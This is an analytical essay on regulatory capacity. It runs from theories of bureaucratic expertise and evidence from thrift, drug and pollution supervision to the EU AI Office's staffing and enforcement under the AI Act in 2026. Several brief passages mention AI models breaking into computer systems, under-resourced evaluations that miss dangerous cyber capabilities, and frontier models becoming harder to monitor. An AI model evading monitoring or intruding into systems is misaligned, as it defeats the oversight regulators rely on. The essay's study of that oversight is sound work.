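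Large errors make any new programme less valuable and weaken the official's incentive to obey the law. A competent official can sharply reduce the risk of a penalty by aiming slightly closer to what the law requires. An official who often misses by a wide margin reduces that risk only a little by aiming closer, and might as well aim at the policy he or she prefers. When penalties are fairly small, the distance by which a law can move the official's aim is inversely proportional to the largest possible error, Ω, so doubling Ω halves that distance.

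Legislators who foresee this pass fewer new programmes and give officials more latitude in the laws they do pass, because strict instructions would have little effect. So a weak agency may receive wide discretion over a few tasks. In a companion article, *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (2004), Huber and McCarty found that politicians can get stuck in this position, with little incentive to reform either the bureaucracy or the courts.

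Huber and McCarty's historical evidence is suggestive at best. In the decade before the US civil service reform of 1883, each Congress made an average of about 240 changes to the federal code. The average rose to about 340 in the following decade and passed 1,300 as merit rules spread, reaching 80 percent of federal staff by 1920. Huber and McCarty warn against treating this as proof that the reform caused the increase, and much else changed in those years.

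In a related study, *Bureaucratic Circumvention*, Polga-Hecimovich (2013) examined more than 35,000 presidential decrees in Latin America and found that presidents were more likely to bypass an existing agency when its capacity was low. They gave the work to a new body, an outside contractor or the army. A government that sets up a new AI institute when it already has a technology regulator may be bypassing that regulator for the same reason.

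The theory applies only partly to AI. Huber and McCarty assume that politicians and officials know equally well which policies work, which rules out the expertise an AI agency needs. They define capacity as the ability to carry out a decision. Polga-Hecimovich points out that senior officials can be experts while poorly trained subordinates and bad organisation spoil the result. An AI office with brilliant researchers but no working procedure for opening a case would have low capacity in this sense.

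### Why an official would bother to learn

Most of these theories assume an agency already has expertise. Gailmard and Patty (2007), in *Slackers and Zealots*, asked where it comes from. Officials in their model are either "zealots", who care about policy, or "slackers", who care only about their pay. The legislature first decides how much discretion to give an official, who then decides whether to make the effort to become an expert. After making policy for one period, the official can stay or leave for a better-paid job.

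Slackers never learn, because they gain nothing from expertise and will leave anyway. Zealots will learn, but only if they expect to use the knowledge, which requires both discretion and a reasonably secure job. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the effort of learning is valued at 10, a period of informed influence at 7, and the outside pay an official gives up by staying for the second period at 2. An official who learns gains 7 in the first period and, if still employed, a net 5 in the second, so learning is worthwhile only if the chance of keeping the job is above 60 percent. If the pay gap rises from 2 to 4, an official certain of keeping the job would only break even.

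This expertise has a drawback for the legislature, since zealots use their discretion to move policy towards what they want. Gailmard and Patty conclude that the legislature can have "either politicized competence or none at all". The neutral expert of civil service tradition appears in their model only when officials and legislators happen to want the same thing.

A legislature is sometimes better off with clerks than with experts, when little is uncertain or when officials' views are too far from its own. Uncertainty about AI is large, so the model favours experts for AI regulation, provided that politicians can accept their views. It also suggests that if a minister routinely overrules an agency's specialists, or can dismiss them at will, the remaining staff will stop learning, and developers can foresee this.

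Gailmard and Patty's argument covers skills that are worth more inside the job than outside it, and machine-learning skill is not one of them. They acknowledge that people acquire portable skills because the wider labour market rewards them. An AI agency can therefore hire people who already know how to test a model, but it has difficulty keeping them. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) found in a later model that the right pay and promotion policies are quite different when expertise has private-sector value.

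Still, part of the work is specific to the agency. Officials have to learn what developers usually leave out of their reports, which evidence will survive a court challenge and how a previous case against the same firm went. Gailmard and Patty's results hold as long as some of the skill is specific to the agency in this way. Of these models, only theirs gives a clear reason to make the expert an employee, because a consultant on a six-month contract has little reason to learn such things.

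### Experts who don't help

Many people who can evaluate frontier models were trained alongside the people who build them, and some used to build the models themselves. By Kwak's reasoning, they should be especially open to the industry's point of view. Von Knebel cites studies with conflicting findings on whether staff who move between agencies and firms favour the industry.

The deterrence formula can account for this objection by adding *r*, the chance that the agency acts on a breach it has found. The expected fine is then *a* × *d* × *r* × *F*. In the earlier example, if an expert agency with *d* at 0.6 pursues only half the breaches it finds, the expected fine is €45 million and the developer cheats. If a less skilled agency with *d* at 0.45 pursues every breach it finds, the expected fine is €67.5 million and the developer complies. Independence can therefore deter more than additional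 skill, although it does not help an agency that finds no breaches.

A regulator's expertise may even attract attempts at capture. In a 1991 paper on regulatory capture, Laffont and Tirole modelled an agency that sometimes discovers a firm's true costs and can then conceal them in exchange for a favour. The firm has a reason to offer the favour only when the agency has learned something. Hiring experts without protecting them from pressure could therefore give developers more reason to try to influence the regulator.

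A competent agency can also enforce a bad rule. Becker's analysis mostly assumes that offences do more harm than good, and the compliance formula doesn't account for whether the rule is worth obeying. If it isn't, a higher *d* does more damage. Gailmard and Patty's model handles this better, at least from the legislature's point of view, because it sets the value of expertise against the experts' own agenda. But if the legislature wants something harmful, such as using safety powers to punish a political opponent's company, nothing in the model counts against helping it.

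*Law Proofing the Future* draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek to argue that the knowledge needed for good detailed rules is scattered among too many people and changes too fast for any agency to collect. None of the models can resolve this objection. More hiring wouldn't fix the problem, and large firms could shape AI-specific rules to their own advantage. The article argues for relying instead on general law, such as liability for harm, which courts apply case by case.

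Courts have an advantage over regulators because they judge one event that has already happened and don't have to predict a technology. But they need technical evidence too. A claimant who says that a developer was negligent has to show what a careful developer would have tested, and the developer knows far more about that than the claimant or the court. Liability also comes after the damage, which is tolerable for a defamatory chatbot answer but much less so for help with a biological weapon.

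## Does a regulator's capacity change results in other industries?

AI regulation is too new to show whether well-staffed agencies get better results than weak ones. The European Commission has had its powers over general-purpose models for only a few months, and nobody can yet compare two differently staffed agencies that supervised the same developers. Banking, medicines and pollution control have decades of records, including a few cases in which an accident or an experiment changed a regulator's capacity while the rules stayed the same.

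Capacity in these studies can mean how many people an agency has, what those people know, or how free they are to act on it. Staff and hours are fairly easy to count, so most of the evidence concerns them. The argument for AI specialists is mainly about knowledge, for which there is less evidence.

### More people and more time

The most convincing study examines a regulator that lost most of its supervision staff when its office moved. American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, traditionally took deposits and lent the money as home mortgages. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. In September 1983 the regional bank for Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, officially because Dallas was easier to reach. It offered meagre relocation packages, and 37 of the supervision division's 48 employees resigned. Nearly all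 those who stayed were clerks or junior assistants. Two field supervisors then had to oversee almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles. Later in the decade, the norm was no more than three thrifts per supervisor.

Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, treated the move as a natural experiment because it had nothing to do with the condition of the thrifts, and federally chartered thrifts followed the same federal rules in every district. They compared how risk-taking changed in the affected district with how it changed elsewhere. Their measure of risk was the share of a thrift's assets in commercial property loans, land and construction loans, and subsidiaries doing business that the thrift itself was not allowed to do. Congress had given thrifts more freedom to make such investments in 1980 and 1982, and most managers had little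 experience with them.

The 2018 draft of the study, Kandrac and Schlusche's *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, estimates the average increase in this share at about 5 percentage points, or 3.5 after adjusting for local economic conditions and the thrifts' finances. By the end of 1985, the gap had passed 7 points. The affected thrifts also grew 15 to 21 percent faster than the others. By then, thrifts' capital averaged only about 3.5 percent of assets, so even modest losses on the extra loans could have made many thrifts insolvent.

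The oil boom and bust in Texas and Louisiana does not seem to explain the increase in risk-taking. Thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than thrifts in neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district. Similar commercial banks in the affected states, which had a different supervisor, showed no increase at all. In an earlier version of the paper, Kandrac and Schlusche (2017) matched each of the district's 167 federally chartered thrifts with a similar thrift elsewhere and got much the same result. It is hard to think of an explanation other than supervision that fits all of these results.

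Kandrac and Schlusche's figure for failures is less certain. They estimated how strongly risky assets predicted failure among thrifts outside the district, then applied this to the extra risk inside it. This gave an estimate of about 24 additional failures, at a cost of roughly $5.4 billion to the deposit insurance fund. They call this calculation naive, but they had more direct evidence that supervisors closed insolvent thrifts too slowly. Failed thrifts in the district were about three times as likely as those elsewhere to have been below the minimum capital requirement a year before they failed.

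Supervision almost vanished in that district, which is an extreme case. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) studies more ordinary differences, using the boundaries of the Federal Reserve's twelve districts, which date from 1913. In 2014 the largest bank holding company in the St. Louis district had assets of $26 billion, while the largest in the New York district had $2.6 trillion. A mid-sized bank can therefore be one of the most important in its district or a minor one, depending on where it has its headquarters.

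From 2006 to 2014, roughly the top five banks in each district got more than twice the supervisory hours that their size, complexity and riskiness would predict, according to confidential time sheets. Hirtle and colleagues compared these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. Bad loans made up a 15 to 25 percent smaller share of lending at the top-ranked banks. A 20 percent increase in hours went with a 9 to 10 percent fall in earnings volatility. The closely watched banks were no less profitable and did not grow significantly more slowly.

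The comparison is weaker than the one from Little Rock, because a bank that dominates its region may be safer for other reasons. Hirtle and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule this out. They also don't observe what supervisors did with the hours or how good the supervision was.

For medicines, the usual measure of a regulator's results is how fast it reviews new drugs. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) examined 843 new drug applications submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1977 and 2000. Review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional staff. Since 1992 the industry has paid part of the agency's budget through fees, and critics blamed the fees for hasty approvals. In this study, review times depended much more on the amount of funding for staff than on its source.

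That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants AI developers to pay for their own supervision, but it doesn't settle whether industry fees lead to capture. A fee-funded agency could spend as long on each application as a tax-funded one and still be more lenient. The study also has no equivalent of the office move, and much else about drug review changed in those 23 years. Shorter reviews could mean that more people were doing the same careful work or that the reviews were less careful.

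However, Agarwal and colleagues (2014), whose work Kandrac and Schlusche discuss, found no relationship between the number of bank examiners and how lenient regulators were. Going from two supervisors to a normal staff probably matters far more than adding a few more to an office that already works.

### Freedom to act

A randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat produced many more inspections but very little extra compliance. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with the state's pollution regulator, which had strict standards and strong powers, including the power to close plants, but too few inspectors. According to J-PAL's summary of the same title, 481 of the 960 highly polluting plants in the sample got extra inspections, and the other 479 carried on as before. Each plant in the first group was due one visit at the start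 of the year and had a 66 percent chance of another in each later quarter, averaging about three visits a year.

The extra visits were assigned at random, so the regulator couldn't choose which plants got them. When inspectors had a choice, they concentrated on the plants they suspected. Half the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expected to be dirtiest might get ten. The random visits found fewer extreme violators. In a working paper, Duflo and colleagues (2014) estimated that the average inspection cost a plant about half as much in the treatment group as in the comparison group.

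To separate the effect of adding inspections from the effect of assigning them at random, the researchers modeled how the regulator picks its targets and fitted the model to the experiment. In their simulations, inspections that the regulator assigned itself cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The finding that doubling inspections at random achieved little comes from the experiment itself, but the threefold figure depends on the model, because the experiment never gave the regulator extra inspections to use as it liked.

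Letting a regulator choose which plants to inspect helps only to the extent that its staff know which ones are likely to be the worst polluters. Suppose that 10 of 100 plants are extreme polluters and the regulator can make 20 visits. Random visits will find two of them on average. If the staff pick 20 suspects and six turn out to be extreme polluters, they find three times as many. If their guesses are no better than chance, they will still find only about two.

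Legislators can also limit how long officials have to decide. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that review deadlines at the FDA made decisions pile up just before they were due, and linked the deadlines to safety problems after drugs reached the market. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, dispute the link to safety. Even without that link, the pile-up suggests that reviewers were responding to deadlines as well as evidence, which is a reason to be careful about judging any technical agency by its speed.

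An agency's legal powers are a poor guide to what it can do. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) catalogued 409 laws, policies and proposals on online misinformation worldwide and scored the severity of the powers they gave governments, from ordering corrections to imprisoning people. The scores had almost no correlation with a standard index of government effectiveness (about −0.03). Countries in the Asia-Pacific and African groups had the highest average scores, but the most detailed enforcement records came from Singapore and the European Union.

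Abbas and colleagues conclude that formal powers alone do not indicate enforcement capacity. That seems right, although their data can't show how much capacity matters. The index they use describes whole governments, and they did not record the staffing, budgets or expertise of the responsible agencies. Governments that publish little may also enforce more than outsiders can see.

South Korea's record on sexual deepfakes suggests that the gap between a law and its enforcement can be large. Over three years, police made about 16 arrests from 793 reported cases. In the first nine months of 2024, they received 812 reports and apprehended 387 suspects, with a dedicated task force working for part of that time. Parliament toughened the law only in September 2024, so the new powers can't explain much of the increase. But public attention had also grown, and Abbas and colleagues don't attribute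 the change to the task force alone.

### The evidence on skill

None of these studies compares teams of the same size but different training. The thrift study comes closest, because the Home Loan Bank system divided its work between examiners and supervisors.

Examiners checked a thrift's books for technical breaches of the rules, but they could not judge what its loans were worth or ask it to correct anything. Supervisors could evaluate loans and managers, and could press a board of directors for changes. Kandrac and Schlusche trace this division to the thrifts' trade association, which blamed examiners' discretion for many failures in the Great Depression and lobbied to limit it.

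The move to Dallas affected the supervisors most. The examiners, who worked for the federal government, did not leave in such numbers, but examinations per thrift still fell by 28 percent and many were cut to visits of less than a day. The district therefore lost most of its ability to judge the thrifts' books, though it could still do much of the checking. The result is what one would expect if judgement matters, but the district lost staff and authority at the same time, so the loss of judgement may not explain it alone.

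The thrifts' reported capital ratios rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points relative to other thrifts, but the rise came from items such as goodwill and deferred losses. Without these, capital fell by about 1 percent of assets. An official who only compared the filings with the legal minimum would have wrongly concluded that the district was getting safer.

New recruits did not solve the problem quickly. In fiscal year 1984, the share of trainees among the district's examiners was about twice the system-wide average, and risk-taking kept rising. At the start of 1986, other districts agreed to lend 250 experienced supervisors and examiners for six weeks. The number of examinations rose to more than three times the 1985 level, enforcement actions rose 76 percent from the previous calendar year, and extra risk stopped building up.

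These visitors had professional skill but no inside knowledge of the thrifts they examined. That counts against the idea, supported by Gailmard and Patty's model, that the most valuable expertise is specific to the agency. Kandrac and Schlusche think local knowledge might have made the visitors even more effective, and suggest the district's new supervisors gradually acquired it. But 250 is a very large number of visitors, and the study doesn't show whether 50 equally experienced ones, or 250 trainees, would have had the same effect.

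A regulator with skilled staff can still lack information. Inspection teams in Gujarat consisted of an environmental engineer and a scientist, but Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator knew little about how much individual plants polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. Reliable instruments in the plants' chimneys might have helped that agency more than hiring another graduate.

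Cross-country research comes closer to measuring the quality of agencies, though much more crudely. Evans and Rauch (1999) scored the main economic agencies of 35 developing countries on whether they recruited on merit and offered predictable careers. Countries with higher scores grew faster between 1970 and 1990, after controlling for initial income and education. But merit recruitment is not the same as technical skill, and economic growth is a very different outcome from regulatory compliance. A country that manages its civil service well probably does other things well too, which could also explain its growth. The study gives a reason to care about how agencies hire and promote, but it can't show how much a machine-learning engineer would improve an agency's work.

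### From banks and factories to AI

The thrift case is relevant to AI because supervisors left just as the firms were moving into business that was new to them, and the written rules were not enough to distinguish sound construction loans from reckless ones. AI developers are nearly always entering new business, so officials who can judge unfamiliar risks are more valuable than those who can only apply a checklist.

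Thrift regulators at least knew which assets were riskier. Until 1980 their rules required capital of 3 percent against single-family mortgages and 7 or 8 percent against commercial property and construction loans. AI regulators have no comparable scale of risk for what a model can do, and they would have to revise any scale they wrote frequently. Their staff's knowledge would also go out of date faster. An examiner trained in 1975 was probably still useful in 1986, but an AI evaluator who stopped working with new models would fall behind within a year or two. Because AI changes so fast, regulators have a stronger reason to employ people who test models regularly than to hire a permanent corps of experts and assume that they will stay expert.

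Gujarat's inspectors had to choose among hundreds of plants, but there are so few frontier AI developers that an agency could examine all of them every year. Its difficult choices would be about what to examine within each firm, such as which internal system to ask about or which test to rerun. These choices probably take more technical knowledge than guessing which plant is dirty.

The findings on bank supervision may not apply to developers this large. Hirtle and colleagues left the very largest banks out of their comparison because no lower-ranked bank resembled them, so the benefits they found from extra attention come from smaller institutions. They also mention that limited resources could make supervisors ineffective at large, complex banks even if they spend more time there. A frontier developer is much more like the banks that were left out, and it can put more specialists on a single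 dispute than the agency has in total. There are also so few developers that researchers are unlikely ever to get a study of AI regulators as good as the one on thrifts, which relied on hundreds of similar firms.

Harm is also harder to measure in AI than in banking or pollution control. A thrift fails on a particular date at a known cost, and a plant's emissions can be measured in units. There is no agreed measure of how dangerous a frontier model is, and even a count of incidents depends on how they are defined, as California's narrow definition showed. The agency therefore has to judge which risks are serious, which strengthens the case for skilled staff. But outsiders will find it difficult to tell whether those staff are judging well. Bank supervisors eventually learn which of their banks collapsed, but if an AI agency orders an expensive safeguard and no disaster follows, the safeguard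 may have worked or may have been unnecessary. This makes in-house experts harder to hold to account, so there is a stronger case for outside review of their work.

AI developers also hold most of the evidence. Gujarat's inspectors could at least visit the plant, and thrifts had to file standard financial reports, although they still found ways to make their finances look better than they were. Drug review is a closer parallel, because companies run the trials and submit the results. But a company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so it has a strong reason to answer the reviewers' questions. An AI developer in the European Union doesn't need the Commission's approval before releasing a general-purpose model, so officials have to pursue missing evidence themselves.

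This makes skill more valuable, but only to an agency that can obtain the evidence. Well-qualified inspectors in Gujarat still had poor information. An AI agency with a few capable evaluators but no reliable access to models or logs would probably gain more from getting that access than from hiring a few more people.

The 1986 rescue is the best evidence here for borrowing skilled staff instead of employing them. The visiting staff stopped the build-up of risk within months. They could do so because sister offices had trained them on the same rules and could spare them for six weeks. AI regulators can turn to only a few other governments' testing institutes, which have their own work to do and often operate under different laws. An agency that let its evaluators go, assuming it could borrow replacements in a crisis, would be taking a considerable risk.

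## Can the European Union enforce its AI Act with the staff it has?

The European Union probably has enough specialists to study what AI developers send it and to pursue a few serious cases at a time. It does not have enough to test every powerful model itself. Member states are still working out how to staff the national authorities that will oversee most other AI systems.

### Who enforces what

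The AI Act divides enforcement between EU bodies and the 27 member states, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) calls a hybrid model. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. National market surveillance authorities supervise most products built with AI, including "high-risk" systems that sort job applications, score exams or assist in surgery. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the systems that EU institutions use.

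In 2026 a law amending the Act, the Digital Omnibus, moved some of the national authorities' work to the AI Office. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Office's powers over models began, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Office now has sole responsibility for an AI system if the same company developed both the system and the model inside it. For example, if OpenAI sold a tool for sorting job applications, the AI Office would supervise it. If another software firm built the same tool on OpenAI's model, a national authority would supervise the tool and the AI Office only the model. The Office also took over AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines.

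This is a sensible use of scarce skill, because people who already know a model can examine a product built on it more quickly. But it gives a small office more to do, as *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) warned while the law was still under negotiation. The procedures for these extra cases aren't finished either. The Future of Life Institute commented on a draft on 19 November 2026 in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*. The Omnibus did give everyone more time on high-risk systems, whose rules now start in December 2027 or August 2028, according to *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (Help Net Security, 2026).

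The Office also needs the national authorities for its own cases. The Commission can fine a company that refuses to cooperate but, as *Regulating AI Agents* points out, it cannot use physical coercion itself. It would need national officials to force entry to the company's premises.

### What the powers require

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models escalate from requesting information to evaluating models to issuing orders. Before an evaluation or an order, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the case, much as it does in competition law.

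| Power since 2 August 2026 | What the Office's staff must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | Know what records a developer keeps and notice what is missing |
| Interview the developer's employees | Follow a technical answer well enough to ask the next question |
| Evaluate a model, with access to source code if necessary | Choose, run and interpret tests, and keep the model secure |
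| Make a developer's commitments binding | Judge whether the promised safeguard would reduce the risk |
| Order changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Predict what the order would achieve, sometimes within days |
| Impose a fine | Defend technical findings against the developer's experts |

A short-staffed office will be tempted to accept commitments from developers, since they end a case without a fine or a court battle. But assessing them still takes a lot of technical judgement. A developer that understands its model much better than the officials do can offer a safeguard it already planned to build, or one it knows is weak. If the Commission accepts, it closes the case and gains very little.

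### How many people work on this

In May 2024 the Commission announced that the AI Office would employ more than 140 people when it started work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). The office took about two years to reach that size. Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, counted around 85 staff in December 2024, of whom only about 30 were implementing the AI Act. The total had passed 100 by mid-2025, according to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, and was 125 late that year, according to *Regulating AI Agents*. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports a total of 145 on 30 July 2026, citing a Commission official.

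About half of those people don't work on enforcement. The Office has six units, some of which promote AI in fields such as robotics and healthcare. The two units that matter most for enforcement had 72 staff in July 2026, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, which oversees the most capable models.

Other counts of the safety unit differ slightly. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that the unit had more than 40 staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave the lower figure of 36 in late July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation that found about 40 by September. The differences are small enough to come from rounding or from who is counted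 as staff.

At the end of July, the Commission presented a team of 38 new people. McNeil reported that they would begin monitoring AI companies, but according to Soares these were proposed posts that depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The AI Office therefore gained its powers with the staff it already had.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's rules for models, asked for 100 full-time equivalents in the safety unit and 200 for the Act as a whole. Voss had also wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units. A later proposal is for 160 people by 2030. Christoph traces that figure to a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which used it for staff who supervise general-purpose models. According to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item, eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked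 the Commission for the same number in an open letter.

| Proposal | Closest count, July 2026 | Proposed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice chairs, safety unit | 38 | 100 | 62 |
| Code of Practice chairs, all work on the Act | 72 | 200 | 128 |
| Think tanks, supervision of general-purpose models by 2030 | 38 | 160 | 122 |

The last row probably overstates the shortfall, because some of the compliance unit's staff may also work on general-purpose models. *Regulating AI Agents* describes the exact division of work between the two units as unclear.

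If the budget funds all 38 proposed posts and they all go to the safety unit, the unit will have 76 people, about three quarters of what the chairs wanted. Reaching the target of 160 by 2030 looks much harder. The unit would have to add about 30 people a year, all of them specialists whom AI companies would pay far more. The whole Office grew by about 60 people from December 2024 to July 2026, or 38 a year.

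Whether 100 people would be enough depends mostly on how many models the Office intends to test itself. *Regulating AI Agents* compares the Office with METR, which employs 30 people and studies little besides the risks of AI agents. It argues that if one narrow subject takes 30 people, the Office can hardly cover everything. I don't think the comparison fully supports that conclusion, because METR invents test methods and publishes research that the Office can use without repeating the work. But unlike METR, the Office has to defend fines in court and watch every developer, so it also needs lawyers and case handlers.

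With so few staff, the Office has to set priorities. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that pressed the Commission to use its powers, told Soares that the Office should concentrate on the handful of companies with the most capable models. Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, reported that the Office was expected to begin with safety and security problems common to all providers. The second approach helps officials who know less than the companies do, because they can compare the companies' answers. If one developer says that a safeguard is infeasible and a competitor already uses it, officials can see the problem without advanced technical training. Comparison works less well for a risk that only one developer has noticed, or that none of them wants to disclose.

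### Computing power and outside experts

The Office also needs computing power to run its tests. *Regulating AI Agents* found that the Office's strategy for obtaining it was unclear and that the Act gives no guidance on how to do so. The Office could rent capacity from a commercial cloud provider, but then it would have to protect sensitive data and privileged access to a model on the provider's machines. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell much of the world's cloud computing, have also signed the Code of Practice as developers that the Office supervises.

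A shortage of computing power can make test results wrong as well as late. *Regulating AI Agents* cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded more often at cyberattack tasks when evaluation budgets were larger. An office with a small budget could therefore run a well-designed test on a dangerous model, see it fail the tasks, and record it as safe. The Commission's access rules partly address the shortage by letting officials test a model through the developer's own interface, but the developer would then be operating the machines used for the test.

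The Office can turn to its Scientific Panel for expertise. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026 for two-year terms and chose people with experience in fields such as frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing. They advise on how to classify and evaluate models, and the Office can appoint them to carry out an evaluation. The panel can also send the Office a "qualified alert" about a systemic risk, and such an alert is one of the grounds for evaluating a model.

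In 2025 MLex reported that the Commission was relying on these alerts to investigate possible violations in the year before its formal powers began. That year started in August 2025, but the Commission did not appoint the panel until ten months later, so nobody could send an alert for most of it.

The panel also adds less capacity than its size suggests. If each of its 60 members gave the Office two days a month, the total would be 120 days, or about six full-time equivalents, and each member would need time to read into a case. The panel is very useful for a hard question about one kind of risk, but much less useful for the routine work of reading reports and following up answers. Members who work closely with a developer may have to stay out of the cases where their knowledge of the developer would help most.

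The EU AI Office took a long time to fill some senior posts. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in September 2025 that the Office had neither a head of its safety unit nor a lead scientific adviser, although applications for the adviser's post had closed the previous December. The Office therefore had no lead scientific adviser when the duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and developers began reporting to it. By August 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to the post.

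The Commission can also draw on other parts of the EU. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, supports the directorate that houses the AI Office, and Anthropic has offered the agency access to its Mythos model. The Commission's staff for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, could also help. Uuk notes that the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under that law, and describes a proposal by the researcher Lena-Maria Böswald that these staff and the AI Office connect their risk assessments. This would save the AI Office some work on harms to users, such as minors, and to elections. It would help less with risks that arise in training a model, because the Digital Services Act doesn't cover how companies build models.

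### National authorities and sandboxes

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities under the Act, and many were late. That year a civil-society letter published by epicenter.works warned that missing national laws and poorly resourced authorities would leave gaps in enforcement. A year after the deadline, the European Commission was still reminding governments that enforcement depended on authorities that were "properly designated and adequately resourced".

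These authorities have strong legal powers. They can inspect premises without notice, demand the data used to build a system, and acquire a product to take it apart. But they may struggle earlier, when deciding which systems count as high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* describes an expert-led study in which nearly 40 percent of 106 uses of AI could not be conclusively classified. For example, an AI agent that trains staff inside a company may or may not belong to the high-risk category for education. Companies classify their own products first, so an authority has to know a fair amount about a product before it can say that the company misclassified it.

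Germany's draft implementing law of September 2025 proposed 100 full-time equivalents for its national body. That is more than the AI Office had in its two enforcement units combined, but only 1.2 posts per million people in a country of about 83 million. At the same rate, Ireland would have about six people and Malta fewer than one. No government would staff an agency purely by population, but examining a diagnostic system takes the same knowledge of medical imaging in Malta as in Germany, so a small authority can't reduce its expertise in proportion to its population.

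Small countries could share specialists or rely on the Scientific Panel, which supports national authorities as well as the AI Office. But the AI Office and national authorities are competing for many of the same recruits.

Not all of Germany's 100 posts would go to enforcement either. The national bodies also have to run a help desk for companies and a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI systems under official supervision before or during their release. The Digital Omnibus added more sandboxes, including one that the AI Office has to staff. In November 2025 the office planned to hire 53 people for centralised enforcement and a sandbox, according to MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations*. By July 2026 its total staff had grown by only about 20.

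A sandbox takes up the time of engineers, the staff an authority has fewest of. They must agree on a test plan with the company, check that the test doesn't endanger the people involved and interpret the results. In return, officials see unfinished systems from the inside, which teaches them more than reviewing documents can. But participation is voluntary, and companies that want to hide something are unlikely to apply. An authority with four engineers could easily spend most of their time on the firms that worry it least. The engineers may also find it awkward to penalise a company a year after helping it design its tests.

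### The first four months of enforcement

The European Commission says on its AI Act Service Desk that the AI Office has established the "structures and competencies" it needs to use its powers. From August 2025 the Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with the developers of the most advanced models, and it still regards these as its "first tool of choice". It may use its formal powers where a dialogue isn't sufficient. Virkkunen also told Parliament that most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. That background suits the incidents of 2026, several of which involved AI models breaking into computer systems, but it gives little idea of how well the unit could assess whether a model would help someone develop biological weapons.

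Critics mostly object to the Office's size and speed. Christoph calls it "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate". Voss said in autumn 2026 that enforcement was "not on the level" it should be and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing technology. None of this contradicts the Commission's account, because the staff can be competent and still be too few.

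The first formal requests for information, on 24 August 2026, support the Commission's side a little. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, wrote that the Office "has done its homework", and contrasted the requests with the very cooperative supervision of the previous year. Forkast reports that more than 30 providers received them, with one set of questions on safety and security and another on copyright and transparency. (Forkast dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler is closer to the companies that received them.) Sending the same questions to 30 companies takes fairly little work, but reading the answers closely enough to catch a misleading one takes a lot, and outsiders can't yet see how well the Office has done that.

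Uuk recounts that when the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents in the autumn, it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. An office without people who follow the research would probably not have thought to ask about this. The Commission has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on general-purpose models. These can help a small team detect breaches it would never have found alone, although staff still have to separate serious tips from grievances.

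Some of the disappointment with enforcement has little to do with officials' skill. It was unclear how far the Act applied to the Hugging Face breach in July, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. A safety unit of 200 people would have faced the same problem. The Act also lets developers release a model without prior approval, and the Code of Practice often leaves them to choose the safeguards they consider "appropriate". That wording makes skill more important, because officials need to know the field well to argue that a developer's choice was unreasonable. But only legislators can close the gaps. Members of the European Parliament were already complaining in May 2026 that the rules were inadequate for models such as Mythos, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*.

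Politics is another explanation. The New York Times reported that in September Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to tighten AI regulation, given the economic and geopolitical disadvantages if other countries did not follow. President Trump had threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under its competition rules for digital markets. In July, the signatories of an open letter urged the Commission to make full use of the powers it was about to receive. They included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, according to CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, and seem to have worried about politics at least as much as about staffing.

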